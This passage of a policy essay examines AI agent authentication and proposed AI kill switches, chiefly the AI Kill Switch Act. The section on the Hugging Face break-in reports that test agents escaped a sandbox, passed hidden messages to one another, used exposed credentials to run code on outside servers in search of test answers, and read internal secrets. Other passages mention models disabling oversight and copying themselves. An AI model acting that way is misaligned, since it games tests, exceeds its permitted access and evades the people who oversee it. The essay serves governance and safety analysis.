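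Some malicious agents could authenticate themselves, despite the assumption that none could. Most of KillBench's harmful requests went to agents built on ordinary commercial models, and a stalker could likewise use a well-known company's agent, with valid proof of its origin, to collect someone's personal details. A signature identifies the operator but not the user's purpose. In that case it is mainly useful afterwards, because the site owner knows which operator to complain to and the operator can suspend the user.

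To do that, the operator has to know which user sent which agent. If the proof also gave the user's name to every website, shopping through an agent would be less private than browsing. The agent could instead show each site the operator's name and a random number that only the operator can trace. The site could report the number after an incident without learning who the user is.

Owners could abuse authentication as well. A large shop might admit only the agents of companies that pay it, and a small developer might never get permission. A law could require agents to identify themselves and require the largest sites to give a reason, such as a security failure, before excluding an agent. Amazon would then have to show what was wrong with Comet, and Perplexity could no longer present Comet as Chrome. Small sites could still refuse any agent.

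Some protections work even if an agent hides that it is an agent. A limit on how many pages one visitor can load in a minute slows down mass copying and hardly affects an ordinary shopper. A shop can also send a code to the customer's phone before it accepts an order, which stops an agent that has only a stolen password. A legitimate customer who uses an agent has to supply the code, but the agent can then finish the purchase.

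## Should governments and developers hold the kill switch instead?

A website owner who blocks an AI agent protects only that website, and the agent can move on to others. Usually only the company that runs the agent's language model can stop it everywhere at once. Many people therefore want developers to keep a kill switch and governments to be able to order them to use it. In the United States, two members of Congress have turned that idea into a bill.

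### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill would apply only to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. To be covered, a company would also have to offer the system to others through an online service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

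A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would have to consider including graduated steps but could leave them out of the final rules. Under these steps, a company might first slow the system down, then disable one of its capabilities, then suspend it, and shut it down only if the danger was severe. It might also move services that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

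The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, could order a company to use these powers. The secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement. The secretary must also determine that at least one of the following has happened:

- A system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
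- Its unintended behavior killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hid its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The definition of loss of control is so broad that, read literally, it could cover a sales agent that keeps offering customers unauthorized discounts. But any order would have to be proportionate, so that behavior should not justify shutting down the whole model.

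The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would soon ruin it. A company that earned $50 billion a year would lose only about 15% of its daily revenue, and might prefer to pay for a while. The government could also sue for a court order, which would be harder to ignore.

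Rep. Ted Lieu's kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it, though he will be in a stronger position because Democrats are about to take control of the House and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there. In September the Senate blocked a separate shutdown bill by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican (Giella 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Senate negotiators have also discussed letting the government block the release of unsafe models, a decision that companies could challenge in court (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). California may act on its own, since Governor Gavin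 Newsom signed an order in September to explore a kill switch (Digital Journal, *California governor signs order to explore AI 'kill switch'*, 2026).

Proposals for governments or developers to hold the kill switch are older than these bills. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies voluntarily promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. California's legislature went further that year with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) describes a later bill from the same sponsor that instead asked companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. Under the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able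 to halt it with a stop button or something similar. The European Commission may also ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The sponsors justify their bill partly by an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The intrusion made the bill much more prominent but was probably not the original reason for it. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

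On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. They got out through an unknown software flaw and looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for each other in shared storage. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, along with forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't understand what the messages meant. Their repairs happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new message board. On July 10 they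 found login credentials for Hugging Face that people had left exposed online, and the next day they were running their own code on its servers.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company began stopping the tests. By then, Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, and its security team had stopped the activity on its own servers before OpenAI's staff contacted it. The agents had run code on 41 of those servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

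OpenAI thinks the agents persisted partly because they had no good way to give up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. But some agents refused to join in after reading the messages.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have helped, because OpenAI could already stop its own tests but didn't realize it needed to until 54 days after an agent first reached the internet. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never offered to customers. A lawyer might argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents had left the sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing",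 so OpenAI would have a good argument that the exclusion still applied.

Better monitoring would have made more difference. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Giella reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wants mandatory monitoring as a general policy, instead of a shutdown mechanism, because he thinks AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being turned off.

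### The case for a mandatory switch

Supporters of the bill want to require a kill switch before models become harder to stop. The sponsors point out that no law currently requires developers to keep a working way to intervene (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, adds that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. If models get better at this, a company that can stop its system today may be unable to next year.

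ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, is more concerned about delay. Its essay *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, which predates the bill, says that an engineer who notices that another company's system is dangerous might need hours or days to reach and persuade the right people. The group wants companies and governments to have shutdown procedures and suggests an international one. It also proposes drills, such as a five-minute shutdown of all advanced AI services every six months.

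Drills on that schedule would interrupt service for ten minutes a year, or about 0.002% of the time. They would show whether the switch works and which banks or hospitals can't manage without AI. It is much better to learn both before an emergency, but the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require any drills.

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that a company-operated switch also depends on the company's willingness to use it. Controls in the chips could reduce that dependence. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that software safeguards won't be enough for AI that is better than people at finding security flaws. He says in the institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) that it has built a prototype chip-level shutdown.

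Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, but few people would object to an off switch in the abstract. The disagreements are mostly about details. Klaassen and Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it remains dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

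### Could the switch itself do damage?

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article, calls the proposed switch a backdoor, meaning a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit. The US National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government access to them. A year later, researchers found a serious flaw in the access mechanism.

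Comparing Lieu's bill to the Clipper Chip goes too far. The chip built government access into customers' own equipment, while the bill leaves the switch with the company and lets the government order the company to use it. Developers can already cut off models that run on their own computers.

However, a fast, well-rehearsed shutdown procedure would be more useful to an intruder than an improvised one, and the intruder might be the AI. Axios reports that in July, OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool. A model that can do this might be able to disable a switch on the same network. Companies could keep the switch on separate computers and have two employees approve each use, though this would slow a shutdown.

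Even a genuine shutdown order could do more harm than the incident behind it. If a million businesses each lose $100 a day without a particular model, a one-day shutdown costs $100 million, which is the bill's economic damage threshold for a serious incident. Suppose a warranted shutdown would prevent $1 billion of damage. Under the earlier rule for stops that affect many machines, the chance that the shutdown is warranted must be above about 9%. If it would prevent only $100 million, the chance must be above 50%. Suspending one suspicious account requires much less certainty.

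The bill addresses this problem with its graduated steps. The department must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. An earlier version of a model could keep many services running if the company has kept one ready and the customers' software works with it.

But narrow orders can have broad effects. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut out all its customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

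### Models that anyone can copy

Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these models, and the developer can't switch off the copies. The bill may not apply to a company that only publishes weights, because it covers models that companies provide through an online service or a similar mechanism. The secretary could try to change that through the yearly updates to definitions that the bill requires.

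Lieu replies that the advanced closed-weight models, which stay on their developers' computers, are the ones already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). That is a good reason to start with them, but it may not be true for long, because OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Chip-level controls like the Future of Life Institute's, or the chips Buterin proposes that need weekly approval, could stop copies that run on new hardware, but not copies that run on chips people already own.

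Copies that nobody can switch off are also useful to defenders. Hugging Face used its own open models to investigate the July intrusion. If it had relied on a model that another company could shut down remotely, a mistaken shutdown might have left it without help during the attack.

### What if a government misuses it?

Charles (2026) warns in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". That is an exaggeration, because the secretary has to determine that an incident has occurred and a court can review the order. But the June order to Anthropic shows why people worry.

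The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, and Anthropic disabled its Fable and Mythos models (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government published neither the order nor its reasons, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic said that the security weaknesses at issue were minor and that other companies' models had them too. Some people suspected that the government was targeting the company, because the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk in February.

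Supporters of the bill cite the same case in its favor, complaining that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". A dedicated law would at least set conditions and require a report to Congress on each order. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic itself as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair legal process.

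A dedicated law would be an improvement, but the bill doesn't prevent a future government from using export controls again. Its safeguards also have gaps. The three officials involved all serve under the same president, so consultation offers little protection against a president with a grudge. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws, and the bill doesn't require the government to publish its reports to Congress. Outsiders might therefore be unable to tell whether an order was justified.

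The bill could also affect speech. Companies would have to be able to suspend users whom the secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. The secretary could order only proportionate suspensions, and only after an incident. But terms of service often forbid legal speech, and the bill gives a suspended user no appeal. Congress could remove most of this danger by deleting the reference to terms of service.

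CyberScoop also asks why a foreign government would rely on American AI that Washington can turn off. But Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, expects customers to trust systems that somebody can control. The answer may depend on the customer. A bank in Ohio may like the switch, while a ministry in Paris has had reason to worry since June, regardless of the bill.

### Could the public trigger an official shutdown?

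Under the AI Kill Switch Act, citizens cannot formally request a shutdown, and only the company can appeal against one, so a hospital that loses its AI service has no say. In ControlAI's essay, the imagined users of the switch are engineers, regulators and world leaders, but not ordinary people. The reported terms of the Senate draft don't mention a public role either. So none of these proposals gives citizens a formal trigger, meaning a step they can take that obliges officials to respond.

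Some existing laws let the public report problems with autonomous systems to the government. Anyone in the European Union can complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the AI Act, though the authority doesn't have to stop the system. A 2025 California law provides for the public to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. US vehicle safety law goes furthest because it requires a decision. Anyone may petition the Department of Transportation to investigate a possible defect, and the department must grant or deny the petition within 120 days and publish its reasons if it denies it. A pedestrian could file a petition about a robotaxi model that seems dangerous.

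Congress could create a similar right for AI, with a deadline of perhaps two days instead of 120. A petition would lead to a review, not directly to a shutdown, so a mistaken petition would cost little. If a review costs $1,000 and catching a real incident early prevents $100 million of damage, reviews are worthwhile even if only about one petition in 100,000 is right.

Someone has to read the other 99,999 petitions. Most of the public's reports during the New Jersey drone scare produced no useful leads, and an AI agent can write complaints much faster than worried residents can. Officials could start with petitions that include evidence, such as server logs from a company that an agent has attacked. Hugging Face, for example, could have filed one in July.

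Employees often know about a danger first. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before anyone at Hugging Face could have. A bill that Lieu sponsored in May would make it easier for whistleblowers to report concerns about AI (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers*, 2026). The bill might not have helped here, because OpenAI didn't yet understand how serious the signs were, and people rarely blow the whistle on something that looks like a minor fault.

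Citizens could also insist, through their representatives, that a judge or an independent body approve each shutdown along with the secretary. Suppose each approver would allow 10% of unjustified shutdowns and block 10% of justified ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both approvals would allow only 1% of unjustified shutdowns but block 19% of justified ones. Congress could keep more justified shutdowns from being blocked by letting the secretary act alone for the first day.

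A public vote on each shutdown would be worse, even if it could happen fast enough. Half of US adults think AI development should pause, according to a poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite. Many people would probably vote on AI in general rather than on whether a particular system was out of control.

### One switch or many?

The July incident allows a rough comparison of response speeds. Hugging Face, the victim, stopped the intrusion on its servers before OpenAI had connected it to its own models. The government would probably have been slower than either, since the bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they learn of it, and the agents needed only a day to get from exposed credentials to running code. Officials can act much faster where the law sets tight deadlines, such as California's 30-second limit for answering calls about robotaxis.

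Developers can also respond faster. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for the worst cases. An automatic switch would suit agents that act faster than people, but a false alarm would stop legitimate work before anyone could check the alarm.

Unlike OpenAI's defense, Hugging Face's protected only Hugging Face, and the agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own network until July 19. Most website owners also have much weaker defenses than a company with its own security team, and even the best signal in KillBench halted fewer than half of the agents on average.

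Having more people who can stop a system makes it less likely that everyone misses a danger, but more likely that someone stops it by mistake. Suppose that any one of *k* people can stop it, that each misses a real danger with probability *f*, and that each makes a false stop with probability *e*. If they act independently, the chance that all of them miss the danger is

*f*ᵏ

and the chance of at least one false stop is

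1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ

With *f* at 30% and *e* at 2%, a single holder misses 30% of dangers and rarely makes a false stop. Five holders together miss only about 0.2% of dangers, but the chance of a false stop rises to almost 10%, and with 100 holders it reaches 87%. That risk may be tolerable if each false stop delays one delivery robot. It would be disastrous if each one cut off every customer of a major AI model, so a switch that powerful should have very few holders.

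But a switch is easier to capture when fewer people hold it. A hostile government or an intruder needs to take over only one central switch, while thousands of buttons on separate robots would be hard to take over. Those buttons are open to petty abuse, though, like that of the man in Denver who keeps trapping Waymos.

A central switch can also fail for everyone at once, as Waymo's overloaded phone line did during the San Francisco power outage. A button on a delivery robot would still work in a blackout, though it would stop only that robot.
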